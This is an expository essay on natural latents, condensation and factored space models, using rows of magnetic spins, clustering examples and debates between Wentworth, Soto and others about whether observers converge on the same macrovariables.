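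The errors are also far smaller than for the bias. Swaps conserve the total exactly, so both redundancy errors are zero. After ten billion swaps, even the slowest-decaying variation along the row has shrunk by a factor of about e¹⁰⁰, which leaves practically no mediation error.

Changing the starting measure affects how much information the latent contains but not whether it is natural.

The example relies on the swaps being random, since with a known list of swaps the natural latent is the entire microstate. It also relies on comparing the row at two times rather than in two places, so the division into parts helps determine the latent, as the measure did in the gas example.

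### People who nearly agree

The translation theorem requires Alice and Bob to have exactly the same distribution over X₁ and X₂. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that near agreement may not be enough. In its example, Alice is almost certain that a channel copies a million random bits perfectly, while Bob is almost certain that its output is unrelated to its input. Each gives the other's view a probability of 1 in 2⁵⁰.

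About 50 bits of evidence would take Alice to Bob's view or Bob to Alice's, a small amount compared with the million bits in the message. Yet their natural latents differ by a million bits, because the whole message is a natural latent for Alice and a constant is one for Bob, with errors below a billionth of a bit.

Total and staggered magnetisation provide a smaller example. Alice is 99.9 per cent sure that one coin toss has biased all the spins in two large blocks the same way, giving each spin a 0.9 chance of being up or giving each a 0.1 chance. Bob is 99.9 per cent sure that the toss has biased odd and even sites in opposite ways. Each gives the remaining 0.1 per cent to the other's model. Their distributions differ by only about 10 bits, but total magnetisation is a natural latent for Alice and staggered magnetisation is one for Bob, each with a mediation error of about 0.01 bits.

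A commenter on *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* doubted that this is a defect, because short but decisive evidence can rightly change how someone understands a large system. The spin example supports this view, since Alice and Bob will agree about which model is correct as soon as they see one block. But the example is still a problem for anyone who hopes that observers with roughly similar probabilities will have similar macrovariables before they settle such questions.

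An addition to the post partly repairs the theorem. We can construct a latent for any distribution by resampling each part. If two distributions are close, their resampled latents lead to similar predictions about the system. In the channel example, these predictions differ by about 100 bits on average instead of a million. The general bound grows with the number of parts, and the post calls it "mediocre".

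*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* (2024) shows that if a latent remains approximately natural when we change the weights in a mixture of distributions, it is also approximately natural under each of them. For Alice and Bob's two models, the pair of magnetisations, each rounded coarsely, is such a latent. When the ordinary model is correct, the rounded staggered magnetisation is almost always close to zero and adds nothing. When the staggered model is correct, the same is true of the rounded ordinary magnetisation.

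This makes the macrovariable less sensitive to the measure, because Alice and Bob can use the pair without deciding who is right. But they still have to decide which distributions to mix. If they include the model in which the coin biases only the prime-numbered sites, they need a third variable, and each additional model may require another.

### From a latent to a partition

Unlike a macrovariable, which is a function of the microstate, a latent variable such as a coin's bias need not be a function of the observed flips. Wentworth and Lorell call a natural latent deterministic if each part of the system determines it, at least approximately. A stochastic natural latent meets a weaker condition, which for two parts X₁ and X₂ is that once we have seen X₂, seeing X₁ tells us almost nothing more about the latent, and vice versa.

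The unknown bias of the two blocks comes closer to meeting the weaker condition. One block leaves considerable uncertainty about the exact bias, but a second block reduces that uncertainty by only half a bit. The stochastic errors are therefore 0 for mediation and 0.5 bits for each block, or 1 bit in total.

In 2025, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* presented a proof that an approximate stochastic latent guarantees an approximate deterministic one, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found an invalid step in it. In 2026, Lorell proved the result with the help of AI models in *Redux stochastic natural latent implies deterministic*. For any distribution over two finite observables, some function of them has total deterministic errors no larger than a constant C times the total errors of any stochastic latent. The computer-checked proof gave C = 1,771,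 and contributors soon reduced this to 96. They also showed that C must be at least 1.948.

For the two blocks, we can round the overall fraction of up-spins to one of 15 equal bands. The rounded fraction's deterministic errors total about 1.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for the bias. The bands group microstates by total magnetisation, so here a partition of the microstates does almost as well as the unobservable bias.

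The theorem turns a statement about an observer's model into one about macrostates. It holds for every distribution over the two observables, including ones that nobody would use for a physical system, so it gives no reason to prefer one distribution over another.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's *Condensation: a theory of concepts* (2025) proposes another way to find latents, with a stronger result about agreement. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), compares it to organising an information desk. Clerks keep answers in notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to minimise how much text clerks have to fetch for any set of questions.

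In a small example from Kirchner's *Elementary condensation* (2026), a fair coin picks a topic, animals or tools, and each of three words is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". If each word has its own notebook, each notebook contains 2 bits, and a question about the first two words requires 4 bits. But those two words together contain only 3 bits, because they share a topic. If the topic is in a separate notebook tagged with all three words, the question requires 3 bits, the lowest possible. If the topic's notebook is tagged with only the second and third words, the first word's notebook has to repeat the topic, and the question requires 4 bits again.

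A condensation is perfect if the cost equals the entropy of the answers for every set of questions. Suppose two people have perfect condensations of the same variables. For any set of questions, the notebooks tagged with every question in the set together contain the same information for both people, though each person may divide it differently among those notebooks. Eisenstat also proved an approximate version.

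In *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural* (2026), Gillen and Chiang show how to turn a natural latent into a condensation. They give the latent a notebook with every tag and give each observable its own notebook. This makes the agreement between natural latents a special case of Eisenstat's result. They also begin with a distribution over a set of observed variables, so condensation shares the first and third premises of the translation theorem.

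In Demski's account, a coin's bias appears in the notebook with every tag only if the bias is unknown, since otherwise it is background knowledge that no notebook needs to contain. Similarly, the two blocks of spins share 3.88 bits when the bias is unknown and none when it is known to be 0.9. Demski also warns that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame on them, and suggests treating the variables as questions we want to answer. In *Condensation and relevance* (2026), Demski adds that condensation and natural latents both derive a broad correspondence between two people's concepts from an assumed correspondence between a few given variables.

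Kirchner's experiments with small language models show how much the given variables can matter. Kirchner used word positions in short passages as the variables and looked for concepts shared across positions. The openings of children's stories gave clear results, including a feature for "once upon a time there was a". On random web passages, no method beat separate notebooks by more than about 0.1 bits. Kirchner attributes this to using positions as the variables and doesn't conclude that the passages lack shared concepts. The experiments didn't test whether two good condensations agree.

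In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat looks for agreement in cases closer to physics. One is a random walk, in which a particle repeatedly steps left or right at random. We can summarise the walk by the particle's position at a few widely spaced times, then fill in the times between. Two people who choose different times won't have matching latents, but a few of one person's latents approximately determine each of the other's. Eisenstat also asks about the Ising model, a grid of spins that tend to align with their neighbours. Physicists describe the grid near the temperature at which it becomes magnetised by repeatedly coarse-graining it, and nobody has yet worked out what Eisenstat's theorem implies about two different ways of coarse-graining it.

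Both examples come with a probability distribution. Eisenstat is also developing an algorithmic version of condensation, which starts from particular strings of symbols instead. This version measures the information in a string by the length of the shortest program that prints it, so nobody has to choose a distribution for the system. For example, a single alternating row of spins would have a short description whichever ensemble a physicist chose.

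The unknown bias is a difficult case for this version. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* considers a random string in which 70 per cent of the digits are ones. Ideally, one notebook would record the 70 per cent and each digit would have its own notebook. But every digit's notebook needs at least one bit, so knowing the percentage saves no space unless we group the digits into batches. We then have to choose the batches, just as Wentworth and Lorell had to choose their two parts.

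The length of the shortest program also depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant that doesn't grow with the data. This constant is negligible for a long message copied exactly from one place to another. It can matter for two blocks of spins with the same bias, because they share only 3.88 bits and changing the language could easily alter a program's length by more than that.

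## 2024 to 2026: the charge of circularity and the replies to it

The theorems about natural latents take the parts and the distribution over them as given, so they are not circular, but a circularity arises when the theory is used to explain what a word such as "dog" means. In an essay published on 20 March 2024, Wentworth and Lorell suggested that the word refers to the general properties of dogs, which people can estimate from any large random sample of dogs. This would explain how two people who have seen different dogs can mean the same thing. But it also defines dogs using samples of dogs, which Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge looks circular.

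They replied that clustering algorithms face the same difficulty and still work. In clustering, each object is a point and each axis measures one of its properties. A standard algorithm assigns points to clusters using the clusters' current statistics, recalculates each cluster's statistics from its points, and repeats both steps until nothing changes. The algorithm can reach different results, but Wentworth expects only a few distinct ones, which mostly match from run to run. He compares choosing concepts to taking books off a shelf that the environment has stocked.

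### The objection and the two equations

A reader objected in the comments on the essay that someone who compares animals by genome, fur and bark already knows what dogs are like. Because there are almost infinitely many properties, the reader said, the essay had "passed the buck from choice of object to choice of properties". The reader found it interesting that different relevant properties lead to the same clusters, but didn't think this removed the circularity. The reader thought a better explanation would begin with facts about the world, as thermodynamics began with the observation that heat moves things and only later arrived at macrostates, and counted the Telephone Theorem as a step in that direction.

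Wentworth replied with the distinction that the first section used to define a degenerate circle. He takes a circular definition, in the usual sense, to be a pair of equations in which one only restates the other. Clustering instead uses two different equations, which typically have only a few isolated solutions:

membership = f(data, statistics),

statistics = g(data, membership).

Wentworth also granted that the axes are a separate choice, which "has to be handled somehow", and said he relies on the clusters being robust to it. His reply therefore answers the charge that the definition is empty, but not the reader's main question, which was where the properties come from.

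### Four points at the corners of a rectangle

A small example shows how much the axes matter. Two of four animals are 1.5 feet longer than the other two, and within each pair one animal is a stone heavier than the other. With length in feet on the horizontal axis and weight in stone on the vertical axis, the animals are the corners of a rectangle 1.5 wide and 1 high. We use the k-means algorithm to find two clusters. It represents each cluster by the average position of its points and assigns every point to the nearest average.

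If the clusters are the left and right pairs, each corner is 0.5 from its own cluster's average and 1.58 from the other, so no point changes cluster. For the top and bottom pairs, the distances are 0.75 and 1.25, so again no point changes cluster, and both divisions are self-consistent. The algorithm tries to minimize the sum of the squared distances from the points to their clusters' averages, which is 1 for left and right and 2.25 for top and bottom.

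Measuring length in yards shrinks the width from 1.5 to 0.5, although the animals are the same. Both divisions remain stable, but now top and bottom is cheaper:

| Division of the four corners | Cost at width 1.5 | Cost at width 1 | Cost at width 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Top and bottom | 2.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| One corner against the other three | Not stable | 1.33 | Not stable |

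The only other division pairs opposite corners. Both averages then lie at the centre of the rectangle, and almost any small shift of either one breaks the tie.

The example meets Wentworth's condition, since at width 1.5 only two of the seven possible divisions are stable. But the scale of the axes decides which of the two fits the points better, and it can also change the number of stable divisions. At width 1 there are six, because any single corner can also form its own cluster. Statisticians often rescale every property to have the same spread, but this turns any such rectangle into a square, on which the two divisions into adjacent pairs fit equally well.

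Using many properties can help. Suppose that 90 of 100 properties distinguish the left pair from the right pair, the other 10 distinguish the top pair from the bottom pair, and every difference has size 1. If we pick five properties at random, the left-right division scores better than the top-bottom division 99.3 per cent of the time. Wentworth needs this kind of robustness, and it is plausible for dogs and cats, which differ in many ways at once. But the result depends on which 100 properties are listed. If 10 were of the first type and 90 of the second, the opposite result would be equally robust. Picking properties "at random" also requires a probability measure over properties, so the problem of choosing a measure remains.

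There can also be too many solutions even when they are isolated. In another comment on the essay, Adragna pointed out that the members of any subset of a collection of dogs share the properties of dogs plus whatever else they have in common, such as three legs and grey fur. A collection of ten dogs has 1,023 non-empty subsets. Wentworth and Lorell's uniqueness result applies once someone has fixed the parts. Each subset supplies different parts, so the result doesn't limit the number of such latents.

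*Does clustering identify natural kinds?*, a commentary on a debate between Watson and Sterkenburg, similarly argues that an algorithm can construct clusters, but someone else has to identify them with natural kinds. Watson proposes checking the clusters by other methods, such as testing whether patients in different subtypes survive for different lengths of time. For the four animals, we could check whether diet goes with length or with weight. This would give us a reason, independent of the choice between feet and yards, to prefer one division, though we would have to decide that diet matters.

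### A physical circle that meets the condition

Physicists use a pair of equations like Wentworth's to describe magnets. Suppose that every odd-numbered spin in the row of 1,000 interacts equally with every even-numbered spin, at a fixed temperature. Counting up as +1 and down as −1, let a be the average of the odd-numbered spins and b the average of the even-numbered ones. In a large system the many small influences on a spin add up to a nearly steady field, so

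a = tanh(Kb) and b = tanh(Ka).

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. K is the strength of the interaction relative to the temperature, positive if spins tend to align and negative if they tend to oppose each other. Physicists call this a mean-field theory. The averages determine a measure under which the spins are independent, with a bias set by the field, and that measure determines the averages.

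| K | Solutions for (a, b) | Macrovariable that tells the stable solutions apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0, 0) | None needed |
| 1.373 | (0, 0), (0.8, 0.8), (−0.8, −0.8) | Total magnetisation |
| −1.373 | (0, 0), (0.8, −0.8), (−0.8, 0.8) | Staggered magnetisation |

An average of 0.8 means that a spin is up with probability 0.9, as in the earlier examples. Substituting one equation into the other gives a map that multiplies a small deviation from zero by about 1.89, whether K is 1.373 or −1.373, so the solution (0, 0) is unstable. Near the other solutions the factor is about 0.24, so they are stable. Neither factor equals 1, so all the solutions are isolated, as Wentworth requires.

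This circle also rules out arbitrary macrovariables. Even if we write a separate equation for each of the 1,000 spins, all the odd-numbered spins have the same average because they respond to the same field. A bias confined to the prime-numbered sites is therefore not a solution.

Wentworth and Lorell's essay describes the same change for a two-dimensional grid of spins. When neighbours are weakly correlated, distant regions are nearly independent and no latent is needed. When the correlations are strong, the direction in which most spins point is a natural latent, and an observer can estimate it from any large region. So a phase change alters which variables are natural latents as well as their values.

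K appears in both mean-field equations, as the data do in both of Wentworth's clustering equations, and the sign of K determines whether the macrovariable is total or staggered magnetisation. The table of jump probabilities has the same role in the three-state chain, but the degenerate maximum entropy circle has no equivalent. Random swaps of neighbouring spins meet the condition only in part, because they single out total magnetisation as the macrovariable but leave a continuum of invariant measures.

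### Soto on observers and their partitions

In a February 2024 conversation listed in LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, Martín Soto challenged the natural abstraction hypothesis. He asked Wentworth whether pressure is a useful concept only because humans care about large-scale patterns. Someone who cared about the exact position of one molecule might have no use for pressure.

Wentworth answered that pressure, temperature and volume would still summarise everything an observer could use to predict the molecule's later position, because chaos makes the other details useless. Soto objected that an observer who tracks the molecule's position has chosen a different partition of the microstates, and that pressure may give no information about that partition. Wentworth replied that observers don't choose freely which macrostates to track, because their observations determine what they can distinguish.

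Soto inferred that observers with different senses could have different natural abstractions. Wentworth agreed, but expected capable observers to outgrow their original senses, as people did when they built thermal cameras, and to learn whatever other abstractions they needed. Soto thought this made convergence plausible, but considered its extent an open, quantitative question. He suggested defining an abstraction as natural if it is a good summary for most observers on average, and noted that this average, which requires a measure over observers, would be hard to define.

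In a later essay, Soto described the circularity more generally. We can say that pressure matters because it helps to predict temperature or whether a person will survive, but temperature and survival are macrovariables too, and the microstates alone give us no reason to start with them. Soto regards people as large-scale patterns that persist over time, and argues that such patterns will find the world regular because they notice variables written in the same "partitional language" as themselves. A universe that looks random to us might be full of patterns for observers who group its microstates differently. This resembles dust theory, the idea that almost any physical process can be interpreted as carrying out any computation.

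Rovelli had argued that the arrow of time may depend on which variables a system's surroundings interact with. Soto applies a similar idea to regularity in general, and the spins show that he is right if any labelling of their arrangements counts as a macrovariable. Suppose a deterministic rule sends each of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ arrangements to another chosen at random, with no two going to the same one. The row would look like noise to us, but we could follow the arrangements around each loop of the rule and label them alternately 0 and 1. That label is a macrovariable that behaves like a perfect clock, except for a possible slip once per loop.

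But the only general way to write down this partition is a table with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries. A commenter similarly argued that such a mapping might be too large for the universe that contains it. Soto replied that any limit on the complexity of the mapping seems arbitrary. Any exact limit would be arbitrary, but we don't need one to separate a pattern that takes a few bits to describe from one that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ bits.

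### Cost, persistence and a concrete construction

Another commenter argued that unnatural partitions take more energy to use. If "red" meant a scattered selection of wavelengths instead of a continuous range, averages would no longer be good enough, and an observer would need more precise measurements, which take more bits. Erasing each bit takes a minimum amount of energy, known as Landauer's limit. If we divide the wavelengths from 400 to 800 nanometres into 400 steps, specifying the two ends of a continuous range takes about 16 bits, while specifying an arbitrary selection takes 400.

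Erasing 400 bits at room temperature takes a minimum of only about 10⁻¹⁸ joules, so the argument matters mainly for observers who must erase bits repeatedly or have very little memory. It also works better against some macrovariables than others. A macrovariable that compares the row of spins with a typical random arrangement takes about 1,000 bits to specify, but staggered magnetisation requires only the instruction to flip every second spin, so the argument hardly distinguishes it from total magnetisation.

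A third commenter thought that Soto had said too little about persistence, since only some partitions allow patterns that last. Persistence is a much more selective test. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to put a plus or minus sign in front of each spin before adding them. If neighbours swap at random, only the sums with all plus signs or all minus signs are conserved, and both give the partition by total magnetisation. If aligned neighbours flip together, only the two sums with alternating signs are conserved, and both give the partition by staggered magnetisation.

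Persistence doesn't depend on an observer's language either. An observer who reverses the up and down labels on every second spin will describe random swaps as aligned neighbours flipping together, and will call the conserved quantity staggered magnetisation. But this observer groups the microstates exactly as we do by total magnetisation. Observers may give a conserved quantity different names, and some may be unable to measure it, but describing the row differently doesn't change which quantity is conserved.

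One commenter asked for a concrete example of a universe in which two unrelated worlds of patterns share the same microstates. To avoid a trivial answer, the commenter asked to exclude universes whose microstate splits into two independent components, one for each world. Soto replied that this may be impossible, because the example requires the two sets of macrostates to be independent.

We can build a modest version from the row of spins by dividing it into 500 neighbouring pairs and making two lists. The first list records the first spin of each pair, and the second records whether the two spins in each pair agree. Together the lists specify the microstate. At every step, we swap two neighbouring entries in the first list and, independently, two neighbouring entries in the second. This conserves the number of up-spins in the first list and the number of agreements in the second, but not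 total magnetisation.

An observer who sees only the first list and one who sees only the second will find different laws, and neither can learn anything about the other's variable. The second spin of each pair depends on both lists, so the two worlds overlap in space. But the microstate still splits into two independent components in a suitable description, as Soto expected. The example also contains nothing that could observe anything, so it shows that separate conserved variables can coexist, but not that separate communities of observers can.

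The commenters also discussed Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to draw categories around regions of unusually high probability density. One sympathetic commenter conceded that the proposal requires both an objective probability and an objective choice of axes. As Boltzmann's correction shows, giving equal probability to equal steps of energy does not give equal probability to equal volumes of velocity space, so even the location of the highest density can depend on the variables we use.

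### "Territory-first" and the 2026 critique

*The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of his research, gives the strongest statement of the view that Soto was questioning. Wentworth distinguishes a "mind-first" approach, which looks for concepts shared by trained neural networks, from a "territory-first" approach, which looks for properties of physical systems. He illustrates the territory-first approach with a gas in a box. Collisions amplify any uncertainty about the molecules until only conserved quantities remain useful for prediction, so observers must rely on the energy, the number of molecules and the volume. He says this holds for a human, a superintelligence or an alien, because "it is a property of the physical gas".

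In February 2026 a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted this passage and argued that even the gas doesn't support it. The critic accepted the theorems about natural latents but denied that they show which concepts every observer must reach. One reason was that to count microstates, physicists must first divide phase space into cells whose size they choose. Another was that the exact Gibbs entropy never changes, so entropy rises only after someone has chosen a level of description. The critic concluded that different observers could arrive at different macrovariables.

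The argument about cell size is too weak to support this conclusion, because resizing the cells changes the entropy of every state of a dilute gas by the same amount. Resizing them also doesn't affect whether energy is conserved, which is the part of Wentworth's argument that concerns the gas alone.

The critique is stronger against the claim that all other information disappears. As Filan had pointed out to Wentworth, the laws of motion never merge two states into one, so the claim depends on what observers know and can measure. *The Plan* says that even a superintelligence would be uncertain about a real gas. But uncertainty isn't enough if it's concentrated on exceptional microstates, such as those of an expanding gas with every velocity reversed. The critic similarly notes that explanations of the arrow of time add an assumption about the early universe.

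The critic also objected that temperature has no single microscopic basis, since a gas of molecules and a gas of photons can both have a temperature. This is less of a problem for natural latents, which describe what parts of a system share and can differ from one system to another. In Wentworth and Lorell's examples, two gases in thermal contact share a temperature, while two gases that push against each other through a piston share a pressure but can have different temperatures. The constituents on either side needn't be alike. Which variable is natural depends on how the parts are connected, but that is a physical fact observers can check.

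The critic offered another explanation of why different neural networks learn similar concepts. The networks train on photographs, text and code that people made with human instruments and for human purposes, so their agreement may reflect the data they share. Adding more datasets would enlarge this shared sample without making it neutral. *The Plan* proposes comparing networks with different architectures and datasets. This comparison would be better evidence about the gas example if the datasets also came from instruments that group microstates in different ways.

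### Independence under every product distribution

Another response is to stop relying on a single measure, as Scott Garrabrant, Matthias Georg Mayer, Magdalena Wache and colleagues did in *Factored space models* (2024). A factored space describes each microstate by coordinates called factors, and each combination of factor values corresponds to exactly one microstate. A product distribution makes the factors independent but can assign any probabilities to each factor's values. Two variables are structurally independent if they are independent under every product distribution, which happens only if no factor affects both.

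This separates independence that follows from a system's structure from independence that is a numerical accident. In a row of two spins, with each spin as a factor, the first spin is structurally independent of the second. Under the uniform measure, the first spin is also independent of whether the two agree, but only by accident. If each spin is up with probability 0.9, they agree 90 per cent of the time when the first is up and only 10 per cent of the time when it is down.

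The result depends on the factors. We can describe the same four microstates by the first spin and a record of whether the spins agree. The first spin and this record are now structurally independent, and the two spins are independent only by accident. Under the uniform measure, both descriptions make identical predictions. Wentworth and Lorell discuss this kind of indeterminacy and trace it to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Choosing factors is a commitment like the agreed division into parts in their translation theorem. If we ignore the names and order of the factors, there are 3 ways to describe the microstates of two spins by two-valued factors, and 840 ways for three spins.

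Natural latents can partly avoid depending on a particular measure. Suppose one factor is a coin toss and each of the 1,000 spins has its own two-valued noise factor. A spin points up on heads and down on tails, unless its noise factor reverses it. Given the coin toss, the left and right halves of the row depend on different noise factors, so they are independent under every product distribution over the factors, and the coin toss satisfies the mediation condition.

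Redundancy still depends on the probabilities. If each noise factor reverses its spin with probability 1/2, neither half of the row contains any information about the toss.

The factors also don't determine which of the two magnetisations to use. If the noise reverses each spin with probability 0.1, total magnetisation reveals the toss. If it reverses odd-numbered spins with probability 0.1 and even-numbered ones with probability 0.9, staggered magnetisation does. Both are product distributions over the same factors, so a condition that must hold for every such distribution can't single out either variable.

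Sometimes the dynamics gives a reason to prefer certain factors. In the example with two separately shuffled lists, lists that are independent under the initial measure stay independent. If we instead divide the row into odd-numbered and even-numbered spins, the two groups can start independent and become dependent, because the effect of each change in the list of agreements on the even-numbered spins depends on the odd-numbered ones.
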